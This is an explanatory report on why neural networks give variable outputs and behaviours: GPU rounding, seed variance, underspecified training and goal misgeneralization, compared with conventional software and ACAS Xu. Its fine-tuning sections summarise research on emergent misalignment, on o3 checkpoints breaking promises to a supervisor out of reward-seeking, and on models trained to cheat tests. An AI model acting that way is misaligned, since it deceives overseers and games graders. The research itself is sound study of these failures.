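Cankaya found one exception. Some kernels use atomic addition, in which each processor adds its share to a common total as soon as it finishes. The order of addition therefore depends on which processors finish first, which can change between runs even when the inputs are the same. Repeated runs of one compressed 8-billion-weight model diverged for this reason, but they agreed with a different kernel for the same compressed weights.

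Cankaya also wrote a program for ordinary processors that predicts a GPU's results, including every rounding step. In tests on a model with 4 billion weights, it matched all 71 million intermediate numbers compared in one type of layer. This would not be possible if the GPU's results depended on chance.

A hidden input can also be as ordinary as the date. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues noticed that one model's standard prompt template inserts today's date. In test runs that continued past midnight, up to 37.6% of prompts seemed to give different answers on different GPUs because the date in the prompt had changed.

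### Accuracy on twelve set-ups

Yuan and colleagues tested whether answers stay equally good when their wording changes between runs, using four models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Two are reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. The researchers ran each model with greedy decoding on 12 set-ups, one for each combination of GPU type (NVIDIA L40S or A100), GPU count (2 or 4) and batch size (8, 16 or 32).

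The table shows how much accuracy varied on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. Each figure is the standard deviation across the 12 set-ups, in percentage points. FP16 is a 16-bit format with slightly more digits of precision than BF16.

| Model | BF16 | FP16 | 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 |
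| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |

Each AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so a standard deviation of 9.15 points is nearly three problems, enough to change which of two models looks better. The spread was smaller on MATH500, which has 500 problems. There, the same reasoning model varied by 1.04 points in BF16 and 0.12 in 32-bit. Part of the spread on AIME therefore comes from its small number of problems.

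The reasoning models varied more, partly because they could write up to 32,768 tokens, against 2,048 for the other two. Yuan and colleagues also found that these models' two most likely tokens often had very close probabilities. More than 90% of the first model's MATH500 answers differed somewhere between set-ups in BF16, and 2.2% still differed in 32-bit precision.

Running everything in 32 bits roughly doubles memory use and running time. Yuan and colleagues therefore propose LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits just before each calculation. It uses 34% less memory than full 32-bit operation, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverge.

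### Two accounts of the cause

Yuan and colleagues and Thinking Machines Lab agree that rounding depends on the order of addition, but they disagree about why that order changes. Yuan and colleagues attribute the changes to thread scheduling, the order in which the GPU's parallel tasks happen to run. Thinking Machines Lab quotes this explanation but considers it incomplete, because the order in which tasks finish almost never affects the sum in the kernels that a language model uses to produce text.

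If scheduling were responsible, repeating a run on the same machine with the same batch should sometimes give different results. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two large matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got identical bits each time. Cankaya's repeated runs of whole models also agreed, except for the kernels with atomic addition. Yuan and colleagues compared different set-ups and did not need to repeat any of them, so their results fit either explanation. On present evidence, Thinking Machines Lab is right about the usual cause.

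The disagreement affects the choice of remedy. Higher precision makes flips rarer whatever causes the reordering, including a change of GPU, but doesn't rule them out. A fixed order of addition guarantees identical results, but only under the changes its designers planned for.

### The price of repeatability

Within weeks, LMSYS, the organisation behind the serving program SGLang, had built on the batch-invariant kernels to give SGLang a deterministic mode. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reports that 50 trials per test gave up to 18 different outputs in normal mode and one in deterministic mode. Deterministic mode caused an average slowdown of about 34% with the two faster versions of SGLang's attention kernel, and LMSYS recommended it mainly for debugging. At launch, the mode did not support mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through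 only part of the network, or guarantee repeatability on more than two GPUs.

The limit on GPUs arises because large models split their sums between chips. With two GPUs, each adds up half of the terms before they combine the results, while with four GPUs each adds up a quarter. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, fix this by always adding in the same tree of pairs. For eight numbers the order is

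((1st + 2nd) + (3rd + 4th)) + ((5th + 6th) + (7th + 8th))

Two GPUs can each take half of the tree, or four GPUs can each take one pair, and the additions are the same either way. Across 12 combinations of GPU count and batch size, an 8-billion-weight model gave 12 different answers per AIME problem with standard kernels, about eight with batch-invariant kernels alone, and one when the tree was also used. Answers took 22% to 63% longer than with standard kernels.

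Gond and colleagues designed LLM-42 (January 2026) to avoid slowing down users who don't need repeatable answers. In their measurements, when one request out of 11 needed a deterministic answer, SGLang had to use the slow kernels for all 11, and output fell by 56%. LLM-42 generates tokens at full speed and then checks them in groups of fixed size, so that the check always adds numbers in the same order. If the check produces a different token, the system discards everything from that point and continues from the checked version. With one deterministic request out of 11, LLM-42 came within 3% of normal speed. When every request had to be deterministic, it recomputed up to 11% of the tokens.

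CoRun (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, August 2026) keeps the fast kernels and fixes the batch size. It reads each prompt separately, then generates text in a batch of exactly 256 places, filling empty ones with dummy tokens. It produced 15% to 324% more text per second than vLLM's batch-invariant mode. But when the server has few requests, most of the computation is wasted on dummy tokens. With a single active request, CoRun was slower than the batch-invariant kernels at batch sizes above 64.

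The slowdown from making outputs repeatable has continued to shrink. *Detent* (November 2026) reports a median response time about 1.1 times that of the standard software, on models with 30 and 70 billion weights. Providers who still serve variable answers are therefore mostly choosing speed and convenience over repeatability, even though they could now have it with a fairly small slowdown, at least on one type of machine.

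### Different hardware

These serving methods do not guarantee the same output on different types of GPU. Zhao, Yang and colleagues exclude changes in hardware, kernel version, number format and GPU count from their guarantee. *BlockLock* (2026), another deterministic serving system, treats each GPU design as a separate deployment with its own guarantee.

GPU designs differ in ways that software cannot fully control. The fast circuits for multiplying matrices add several products at once, and the number of products and the rounding vary between chip generations. NVIDIA does not document these details. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues ran three models on three NVIDIA designs with greedy decoding in BF16. The output text differed on at least one of the GPU designs for between 31% and 100% of problems, depending on the model and the test.

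Their remedy avoids the fast circuits and does the arithmetic in a fixed order on simpler ones that follow a published rounding standard. It made the results of the model's linear layers, which do most of the arithmetic, identical on all three designs. It did not cover attention, the operation that lets a model draw on earlier tokens. In one of the 12 tests, that gap changed one token out of 381,426 but did not affect the final answer. Whether the method works on chips from other manufacturers is still unknown.

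An auditor who wants to check a provider's answers on different hardware can currently either accept small differences or imitate the provider's GPU exactly. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) takes the first approach. It feeds the provider's text into a trusted copy of the model and compares the token the copy would choose at each position with the provider's. With the same random seed, more than 98% of tokens match, because the copy always continues from the provider's text and one mismatch therefore doesn't cause others. If the provider has secretly changed the model, the disagreements are larger. Cankaya's program takes the second approach, but it requires knowing the hardware, the software and the batch size, and so far it works only for NVIDIA chips.

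### Conventional code under the same test

Conventional programs can also give different outputs for the same input, for much the same reasons. In a short example from Thinking Machines Lab, a program with no neural network takes eight numbers that should add up to zero, shuffles them 10,000 times and adds them in each order. It gets 102 different totals. An engineering or weather simulation has the same problem if it divides a long sum among many processors and adds the partial sums in the order they arrive.

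A program's output can also change when the software it relies on changes. Cankaya notes that different versions of a standard mathematics library return slightly different values for some inputs. A program that calls such a library may therefore give a different answer after the library is updated, even if its own code stays the same.

Thread races are more serious because they can produce large errors. Suppose two threads (parts of a program that run at the same time) each add 1 to a counter that is at 5. If one finishes before the other starts, the counter ends at 7. If both read the 5 before either writes its result, both write 6 and one addition is lost. A test may pass thousands of times before this timing occurs. Programmers prevent this with locks, which make one thread wait for the other and slow the program somewhat.

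Multicore avionics systems closely parallel the shared language-model server. Their programs run at the same time on separate cores but share memory and the connections to it. Suppose an altitude controller must deliver its result within 8 milliseconds. It needs 4 when it runs alone and 9 when the other cores are using the memory heavily. The calculation is the same in both cases, but on the busy processor the result arrives late, and the rest of the system may act on an old value. The other programs are a hidden input to the controller, just as other users' requests are to a language model.

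Aviation regulators accept multicore processors under conditions set out in AMC 20-193 in Europe and AC 20-193 in the United States. They ask manufacturers to identify how programs on different cores can interfere, and to verify that each program still has enough time. A common precaution is to reserve a fixed time slot for each program, even if it doesn't need all of it. Like CoRun's dummy tokens, this wastes some capacity so that other work running at the same time cannot affect the result.

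A small error can have a larger effect in a language model than in many conventional programs, because the model feeds each output back in as input, so one changed token can lead to a different essay. In a sum, an error in the last digit usually stays in the last digit. Some conventional programs also reuse their outputs as inputs, and a weather simulation can turn a rounding difference into a different forecast after enough steps. Even without feedback, a program that warns the crew when the altitude gap exceeds 300 feet can give a different answer if rounding moves the gap from just below 300 to just above it.

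### The network and the service

Thinking Machines Lab reduced the number of different outputs from 80 to one without changing the model's weights, so the variation came from how the server did the arithmetic. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) provides supporting evidence from four models on NVIDIA and Huawei chips. Changing the other requests in a batch shifted token probabilities by similar amounts in every model, as one would expect if rounding were the cause.

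The weights still affect how much the rounding matters. A network that gives one token a much higher probability than the others at every step will produce the same text on almost any machine, but rounding differences can change the output of a network whose top tokens are often nearly tied. Repeated runs on varied set-ups therefore measure a property of the network, which is how often these near-ties occur.

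A network's weights and architecture define one function in exact arithmetic, but a computer runs a rounded version of it. Each combination of hardware, kernels and batch size can give a slightly different version, though each version is deterministic. A safety test on one version is not necessarily evidence about another, as the nine-point spread on AIME shows, so the test record should state the full set-up. The same applies to a conventional numerical program moved to a new compiler or processor.

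A runway sign detector on an aircraft avoids most of these difficulties. Its designers choose the computer, fix the software version and can process one image at a time, so its images are not batched with other users' requests. The detector also doesn't use its outputs as inputs, so a rounding difference in processing one image cannot affect the next.

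## Training experiments: one dataset, many possible behaviours

A network can give the same output on every run even when its training examples did not determine that output. Training fits the network to a finite list of examples, but the finished network gives an output for every input it could receive.

### Counting the functions that fit

Suppose an alarm takes a yes or a no from each of three smoke detectors, A, B and C, and either sounds or stays silent. There are eight possible inputs, and an engineer has the right answer for six of them. The alarm should stay silent when no detector reports smoke, or when only B or only C does. It should sound when only A and B report smoke, when only A and C do, and when all three do.

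The examples leave out A alone, and B and C together without A. Each of these cases can go either way, so 2 × 2 = 4 functions fit:

| Rule | A alone | B and C without A |
|---|---|---|
| Sound if A reports smoke | sound | silent |
| Sound if at least two detectors report smoke | silent | sound |
| Sound if A and at least one other report smoke | silent | silent |
| Sound if A reports smoke, or if both B and C do | sound | sound |

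Holding back some of the six examples as test data would not help the engineer choose, because every rule in the table gets all six right.

A single unit of a network can compute any of these rules. It counts each yes as 1 and each no as 0, adds up the weighted inputs, and sounds the alarm if the total reaches a threshold. With weights of 1, 1 and 1 and a threshold of 2, the alarm sounds when at least two detectors report smoke. With weights of 2, 1 and 1 and the same threshold, smoke at A alone is enough. Both settings get all six examples right, so a training method that changes the weights only after a wrong answer would keep whichever setting it started with. As in the altitude network, the starting weights would determine the output in a case the examples leave open.

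With twenty yes/no inputs there are 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible cases. An engineer who labels a million of them has covered 95% and left 48,576 unlabelled. The labels fit 2^48,576 different functions, a number with 14,623 digits. For any one unlabelled case, exactly half of these functions output yes, so the examples alone give no reason to prefer either answer.

The architecture, the optimizer and the random seed together determine which of the functions that fit the examples the network learns. The architecture rules some functions out. For example, a single unit with a threshold can compute only 104 of the 256 possible functions of three yes/no inputs, though those 104 include all four alarm rules. The optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights, reaches some functions more easily than others. The random seed usually sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. The resulting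 function usually works well on inputs that resemble the training data. If it didn't, machine learning would hardly work, since almost all of the 2^48,576 functions do about as well as coin flips on the open cases.

A programmer given only the six examples would also have to guess. But programmers normally get a rule such as "sound the alarm if at least two detectors report smoke". That rule determines the output in all eight cases, and it would do the same for all 1,048,576 cases if there were twenty detectors.

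### A hundred copies of BERT

Researchers can measure how much the seed affects the result by training the same network many times and changing only the seed. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) did this in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They took BERT, an early language model that its developers had pretrained on a large amount of general text, and fine-tuned 100 copies of it, meaning that they trained each one further on a narrower task. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and saw the same examples, differing only in the starting weights of a small final layer and the order of the examples.

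The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, as "She turned to him" follows from "Finally she turned back to him". On ordinary test pairs, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs on average.

The researchers then tested the 100 copies on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence follows whenever all its words appear in the other sentence in the pair. This fails when the words change roles. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". The table shows the copies' accuracy on pairs for which this shortcut gives the wrong answer. Guessing would score 50%.

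| Kind of sentence | Lowest copy | Average | Highest copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Extra phrase ("the judge behind the manager") | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Relative clause ("the banker who the tourists saw") | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| Joined nouns ("the presidents and the tourists") | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Passive ("were helped by the managers") | 0% | 1% | 4% |

The ordinary test did not reveal these differences. Two copies with nearly the same score could handle "the doctor visited the lawyer" completely differently. However, every copy failed on passives, so the cause must be something they shared, such as the training sentences or the pretrained weights, rather than the seed.

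McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many low points that fit the training data equally well, and that small chance differences determine which one a run ends in. A later analysis by Juneja and colleagues, described in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), supports this. They grouped the 100 copies by whether a path of low loss connects their weights, and got essentially the same two groups as when sorting the copies by their HANS results.

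### Underspecified training

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different networks that do equally well on ordinary test data. They distinguish this from faults caused by the data. For example, one skin-cancer network relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. Because the marks improve the test score, retrained copies should all learn to use them and fail in the same way on unmarked skin, whereas networks from an underspecified procedure fail in different ways.

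D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of a larger classifier, BiT. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation across copies in percentage points.

| Test photographs | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
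| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |

The accuracy of ResNet-50 copies varied more than ten times as much on pixelated photographs as on ordinary ones, and a copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs did not predict its accuracy on pixelated ones. Two ResNet-50 copies disagreed on 51% of the images in ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in varied settings and positions, but on only 25% of the ImageNet photographs showing the same kinds of object.

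The medical evidence supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease varied more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on ordinary test images. A difference that large would rarely occur by chance (p = 0.007). Ten copies of a skin-condition network varied in accuracy on some skin types, but sampling noise could explain most of this variation. It looked systematic for only one skin type (p = 0.03), and D'Amour and colleagues call the result exploratory.

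In a language experiment, the researchers pretrained a large version of BERT five times and fine-tuned each result 20 times. All 100 networks scored between 96.0% and 96.5% on a task of working out whom a pronoun refers to. They also measured how closely each network's choices followed the actual share of women in different professions, using sentences that made the right answer clear. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, and the more accurate networks did not consistently rely less on gender.

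People know the right answer to nearly all of these test questions. A pixelated image of a dog still shows a dog, and English grammar determines who visited whom. The task was well specified even though the training procedure was underspecified, so these failures are not cases of unspecified generalization.

### One bit in one weight

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, tested how small a difference between two training runs could be and still produce different networks. They trained a 14-layer image classifier on 50,000 small photographs, repeating the training 100 times for each source of randomness, including the starting weights, the order of the photographs, random cropping and flipping, and variation in the GPU's arithmetic. When all the sources varied, two networks gave different labels to 10.7% of the test images on average,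 although their overall accuracy stayed close to 90%.

The researchers then fixed every source of randomness, which made training deterministic, and changed one starting weight by the smallest amount that a 32-bit number allows, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. The resulting networks' predictions differed on 10.6% of the images, almost as many as with all the randomness switched on. After three passes through the data, one pair of runs had accuracies of 41% and 31%, though both ended at about 90%.

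In simple models without a hidden layer, a one-bit change did not change the answer for any test image. Adding a single hidden layer brought the disagreement back.

The problem therefore remains even when training is deterministic. If an engineer fixes the seed and the arithmetic, training produces the same network every time, just as a compiler produces the same program. But a different seed would have produced a different network with an equally good score, and the data give no reason to prefer the one the engineer got.

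Researchers disagree about when in training these differences arise. Summers and Dinneen kept runs identical for the first 50 passes through the data, then gave them different seeds, and found nearly as much variation at the end as in runs with different seeds from the start. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, found that a tiny disturbance early in training reliably makes two runs diverge, but that this effect weakens quickly as training proceeds. The findings may be compatible, because a new seed keeps disturbing training until it ends, while a single small disturbance does not.

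Two networks can disagree without one being worse than the other. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports the results of fine-tuning two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each. For the smaller model, the error rate on one test set had a standard deviation of 0.80 points between runs. The estimated standard deviation with unlimited test data was only 0.21 points, so most of the variation came from which test sentences each copy happened to get right. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so some copies really were worse.

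### Newer and larger models

Language models have grown much larger since BERT, and their general skills seem fairly stable across seeds. *PolyPythias* (2025) compares 50 pretraining runs, ten for each of five model sizes between 14 million and 410 million weights, and finds that training was highly consistent, apart from a few outliers. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests an extra training stage on models with 3 billion weights. The extra stage's effect on each task category had the same direction for all three seeds.

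In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), as in Summers and Dinneen's work, varying one source of randomness produced almost as much variation in results as varying them together. Five runs of a model with 300 million weights had a standard deviation in final loss of 0.0082 when both the starting weights and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, and 0.0072 when only the data order varied.

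The differences are even larger on inputs unlike the training data. *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) describes models that learned to add numbers of up to 16 digits, using the same data and five different sets of starting weights. Accuracy was stable at those lengths but varied widely for numbers of 17 to 32 digits, which appeared in training only in related tasks. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that runs on a similar addition task split into some that learned to add longer numbers and others that failed, instead of clustering around an average.

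Seeds can also change safety results. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that a model with about a billion weights had a harmfulness score of either 0.73 or 0.82 after the same fine-tuning, depending on the seed. That was the most extreme case, and fine-tuning made the model more harmful with every seed.

Such comparisons are rare for large models because fine-tuning them repeatedly is expensive (*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, 2025). Most evidence about more capable models therefore comes from experiments that vary the training data or the test situation instead of the seed.

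### Two goals that fit the same rewards

In reinforcement learning, a network called an agent chooses actions, and training strengthens the choices that lead to reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character avoids obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else. In every training level, the coin was at the right-hand end.

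The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward in every training level, and the agent had mostly learned to go right. It still collected the coin somewhat more often than an agent that could not see it would have, so the coin had some effect on its behaviour.

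A further test ruled out the possibility that the agent was heading for the wall at the end of each level. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got that far.

This behaviour was consistent across several training seeds, whereas the copies of BERT differed from one another. The architecture and training method seem to have made one behaviour more likely than the other, perhaps because going right is easier to learn. Training several copies and checking whether they agree would therefore not have revealed the problem.

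More varied training data fixed the problem. Placing the coin at random in only 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which training with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them everywhere.

The scoring rule made it clear that the CoinRun agent was wrong to ignore the coin. Langosco and colleagues also ran an experiment with no clear right answer. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Neither the training levels nor the reward covered this choice, so it was a mistake only if the designers cared more about shape than colour. This is unspecified generalization in the strict sense, although the agent's behaviour was quite regular.

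### Narrow fine-tuning with broad effects

Fine-tuning a language model on one subject can change its behaviour on others. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises an experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on answers containing code with security holes. The models then gave toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what developers intend.

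Betley and colleagues included two controls. Fine-tuning on secure code did not have the effect, so training on code in general was not the cause. Fine-tuning on insecure code did not have the effect either when the examples presented the code as educational, so insecure code had the effect only when it came without an innocent explanation.

Later work found large effects with other subjects. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tests three models, one narrowly fine-tuned on medicine, one on finance and one on sports. Each model answered 168 questions outside its training subject, with eight answers per question. The medical model gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time, the finance model 34.5% and the sports model 27.3%.

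Even harmless examples can have such effects. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), every training example was appropriate in its own context, so checking the examples one by one would not have revealed the problem. But the models carried the behaviour into contexts where it was inappropriate. On questions about gender equality, the rate of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4%, depending on the model, to 29.2–51.1%.

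The outcome also depends on the starting model. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) applied the same insecure-code fine-tuning to checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in pretraining. Some checkpoints became more misaligned and others became slightly safer, so the fine-tuning data alone did not determine even the direction of the change.

However, some evidence suggests that the result is not a matter of luck. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) describes a search for training schedules that would fit one narrow dataset equally well but leave the model better behaved elsewhere. The search found no strong examples. The model's internal activity before fine-tuning also helped predict how misaligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) also reports that, across four behaviours and two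 models, a behaviour learned under a system prompt spreads less if that prompt describes a character far from the model's usual one.

Engineers may therefore come to predict some of these effects, but they will learn little from a single misalignment rate. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) scores eight kinds of misbehaviour separately, using 3,202 test items and matched harmless fine-tunings as controls. Models with the same overall rate can misbehave in quite different ways.

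### When the second goal is a high score

In CoinRun, researchers could separate the two goals by moving the coin. This is harder if the unintended goal is a high score itself. Suppose an automatic grader scores a language model during reinforcement learning. A model that does whatever the grader rewards will behave exactly like one that does what its developers want, as long as the grader rewards the right thing. More varied training tasks may not separate the two, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward does well on those tasks too.

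Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and a company leadership that wants honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could finish only by using it.

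The models came from a training run of OpenAI's o3, without safety training. For an early checkpoint, the copy whose documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task broke its promise 40% of the time, compared with 24% for the copy whose documents described a grader that rewards honesty. For a late checkpoint, the figures were 87% and 9%. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training, and a second test of honesty showed a similar pattern.

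To test whether later checkpoints simply respond more strongly to any new documents, the researchers set various authorities against one another on harmless matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across four checkpoints and 14 tasks, the models increasingly followed the grader's preferences. The results changed comparatively little when the documents set users against the company's leadership, or either of them against European law. The grader's growing influence was clear on two of the four main tasks, but the results were mixed on the other two.

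These results come from one training run, and the style tests covered only coding tasks, but they are still good evidence that a model can keep its promises for a reason its developers did not intend. A related check on models that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests supports the method. Cheating raised the grader's influence on a coding habit from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in another.

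### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

People who write programs from the same specification also produce different results. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two universities to independently write the same program, which had to decide from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers wanted to test N-version programming, in which several programs run side by side and the majority answer wins. The method works best if the programs fail on different inputs.

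Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran a million more and compared the outputs with those of another, heavily tested program. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 tests. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 tests, including two tests on which eight programs failed.

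Some students made the same subtle mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but gives wrong results in borderline cases on a computer. Others checked whether three points lie on a line by testing for an angle of 0 degrees and forgot 180 degrees.

*A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* responds to supporters of N-version programming who criticised the experiment. The experiment did have limits, since it used only one problem, no program exceeded 1,004 lines, and most of the students had little professional experience. Butler and Finelli argue more broadly, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, that no experiment can justify assuming independent failures at the extreme reliability that life-critical systems need. The method is attracting interest again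 because, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), language models have made it cheap to produce many versions of a program.

Copies of a network can also share mistakes. All 100 copies of BERT mislabelled the same 526 of the 9,815 ordinary test pairs, which would be practically impossible if each copy had failed independently on 16% of the pairs. Neither variation between versions nor shared failure distinguishes networks from conventional code.

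For every radar test, the specification determined all 241 values that a program had to return, so if two programs disagreed, at least one was wrong. The researchers could trace the error to particular lines, and they found and corrected 45 faults. By contrast, there may be no error when two copies of a maze agent choose different objects and no document specifies whether shape or colour matters.

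Engineers often repair a neural network by adding examples and retraining it. This can change answers unrelated to the fault, whereas correcting one line of a program usually leaves unrelated parts alone. In Summers and Dinneen's experiment, retraining on the same data changed about a tenth of the answers.

The radar specification was unusually good, however. Knight and Leveson had removed ambiguities that an earlier experiment exposed, and they answered the students' questions by email. If they had asked for a program that "flags suspicious objects", the 27 versions might have differed on many inputs, with no way to tell which was right. Part of the contrast between networks and code therefore comes from the tasks people give them, because engineers tend to use networks where they cannot write down a complete rule.

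### Written principles as specifications

Developers of language models can reply that they now have specifications too. OpenAI publishes a document describing how its models should behave, and some developers write similar documents called constitutions. Developers also run large collections of tests.

The reply is right about much of the evidence. Under a rule against harmful answers, the models fine-tuned on insecure code clearly misbehaved, regardless of what their training data left unspecified. The HANS test has a right answer for every pair of sentences. Retrained copies differ, so engineers can also use such tests to choose a good one.

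But written principles leave far more undecided than the radar specification did. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) compares the answers of five OpenAI models with the company's published rules. In scenarios where the models' answers differed most, all five broke the rules together 5 to 13 times as often. In some of these scenarios two principles conflicted directly, and in others the rules allowed very different answers. Three leading models used as judges agreed only moderately on which answers followed the rules. *Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that when principles conflict or leave gaps, the model's behaviour depends on the people who rate answers and on the training algorithm.

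A programmer turns a requirement into instructions that apply to every input it covers, whereas developers of language models turn a written principle into a finite set of training examples or scores, which many functions can fit. A network may therefore follow the principle in every test for an unintended reason. The late o3 checkpoint, for example, might have seemed to follow a principle of honesty if its testers had described only a grader that rewards honesty.

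Tests have the same limit, since each checks only the inputs somebody thought to include. McCoy and colleagues found the differences between their copies because HANS tests for a shortcut researchers already suspected. If engineers can list every input and a specification gives the right output for each, they can check a network on all of them without guessing which shortcut it has learned.

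## Aircraft collision avoidance: one function as a table and as a network

ACAS X is a family of aircraft collision-avoidance systems whose development the FAA leads. Its decision logic exists both as a table of numbers that a computer looks up in flight and as a set of small neural networks trained to imitate that table. Because the task and the intended outputs are the same for both, this is nearly a controlled comparison. Engineers also come close to having a right answer for every input and a list of inputs short enough to run through, which is a rare combination.

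ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, chooses one of five advisories every second: clear of conflict (no turn needed), or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one by 3. The choice depends on seven inputs. Five describe the encounter as seen from above: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. The other two are the time until the aircraft are no longer safely separated in altitude, and the previous advisory.

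### Computing the table

Nobody wrote the table's entries by hand. Engineers described the task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in them, the probability that an action in one state leads to each possible next state, and a reward for each action. Near-collisions carry a large penalty, and unnecessary alerts a small one. A computer then works out a score Q for every action a in every state s, starting from zero and repeating this update until the scores settle:

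Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × sum over s′ of T(s′ | s, a) × (best score available in s′)

R is the immediate reward, T is the probability of moving to state s′, and γ is a discount that gives later rewards slightly less weight.

Suppose a near-collision scores −100, an alert scores −1, and future scores are not discounted. In some state, flying on leads to a near-collision with probability 0.1, and turning with probability 0.01. Flying on scores −10 and turning scores −1 − 1 = −2, so the system advises a turn. If the intruder is further away and the probabilities are 0.005 and 0.001, flying on scores −0.5 and turning −1.1, so the advisory is "clear of conflict". The calculation uses probabilities, but the finished table always gives the same scores for the same state.

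*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) explains that the table is too large for existing aircraft computers. The full calculation produces hundreds of gigabytes of data. Even after engineers reduced the table to 120 million grid points with five scores each, it took up more than 2 gigabytes, and existing aircraft computers would need it to be below about 120 megabytes. Modern hardware could hold the table, but getting new aircraft hardware approved is slow and expensive.

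The table is conventional software, but its design intent is also hard to read. A reviewer can see why an alert carries a one-point penalty, but could not tell which requirement any one of the 600 million scores serves.

### Training the imitation

Julian and colleagues trained a network with about 600,000 weights to reproduce the scores. The network took up 2.4 megabytes, roughly a thousandth of the table's size, and its advisory differed from the table's at 2.02% of the grid points.

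Ordinary squared error worked badly as a loss because the best two advisories often have nearly equal scores, and a small error can reverse their order. A network trained with it reproduced the table's turning advisories only 72–74% of the time. Julian and colleagues therefore put a heavier penalty on errors that made the best advisory look worse or another look better, which raised the share to 90–94%.

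The single network took 50 times as long as a table lookup. Forty-five small networks, one for each combination of nine time values and five previous advisories, replaced it and were slightly faster than the table. In 10 million simulated encounters, the final networks and an updated table had almost the same rate of near-collisions (1.451 and 1.472 per 10,000 encounters), though the networks reversed the direction of a turn somewhat more often. Simulations like these leave most possible encounters untested.

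### Proving selected properties

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) uses a constraint solver to prove properties of the 45 networks. The solver searches for an input that violates a property. If it proves that none exists, the property holds throughout the stated range, including between the grid points.

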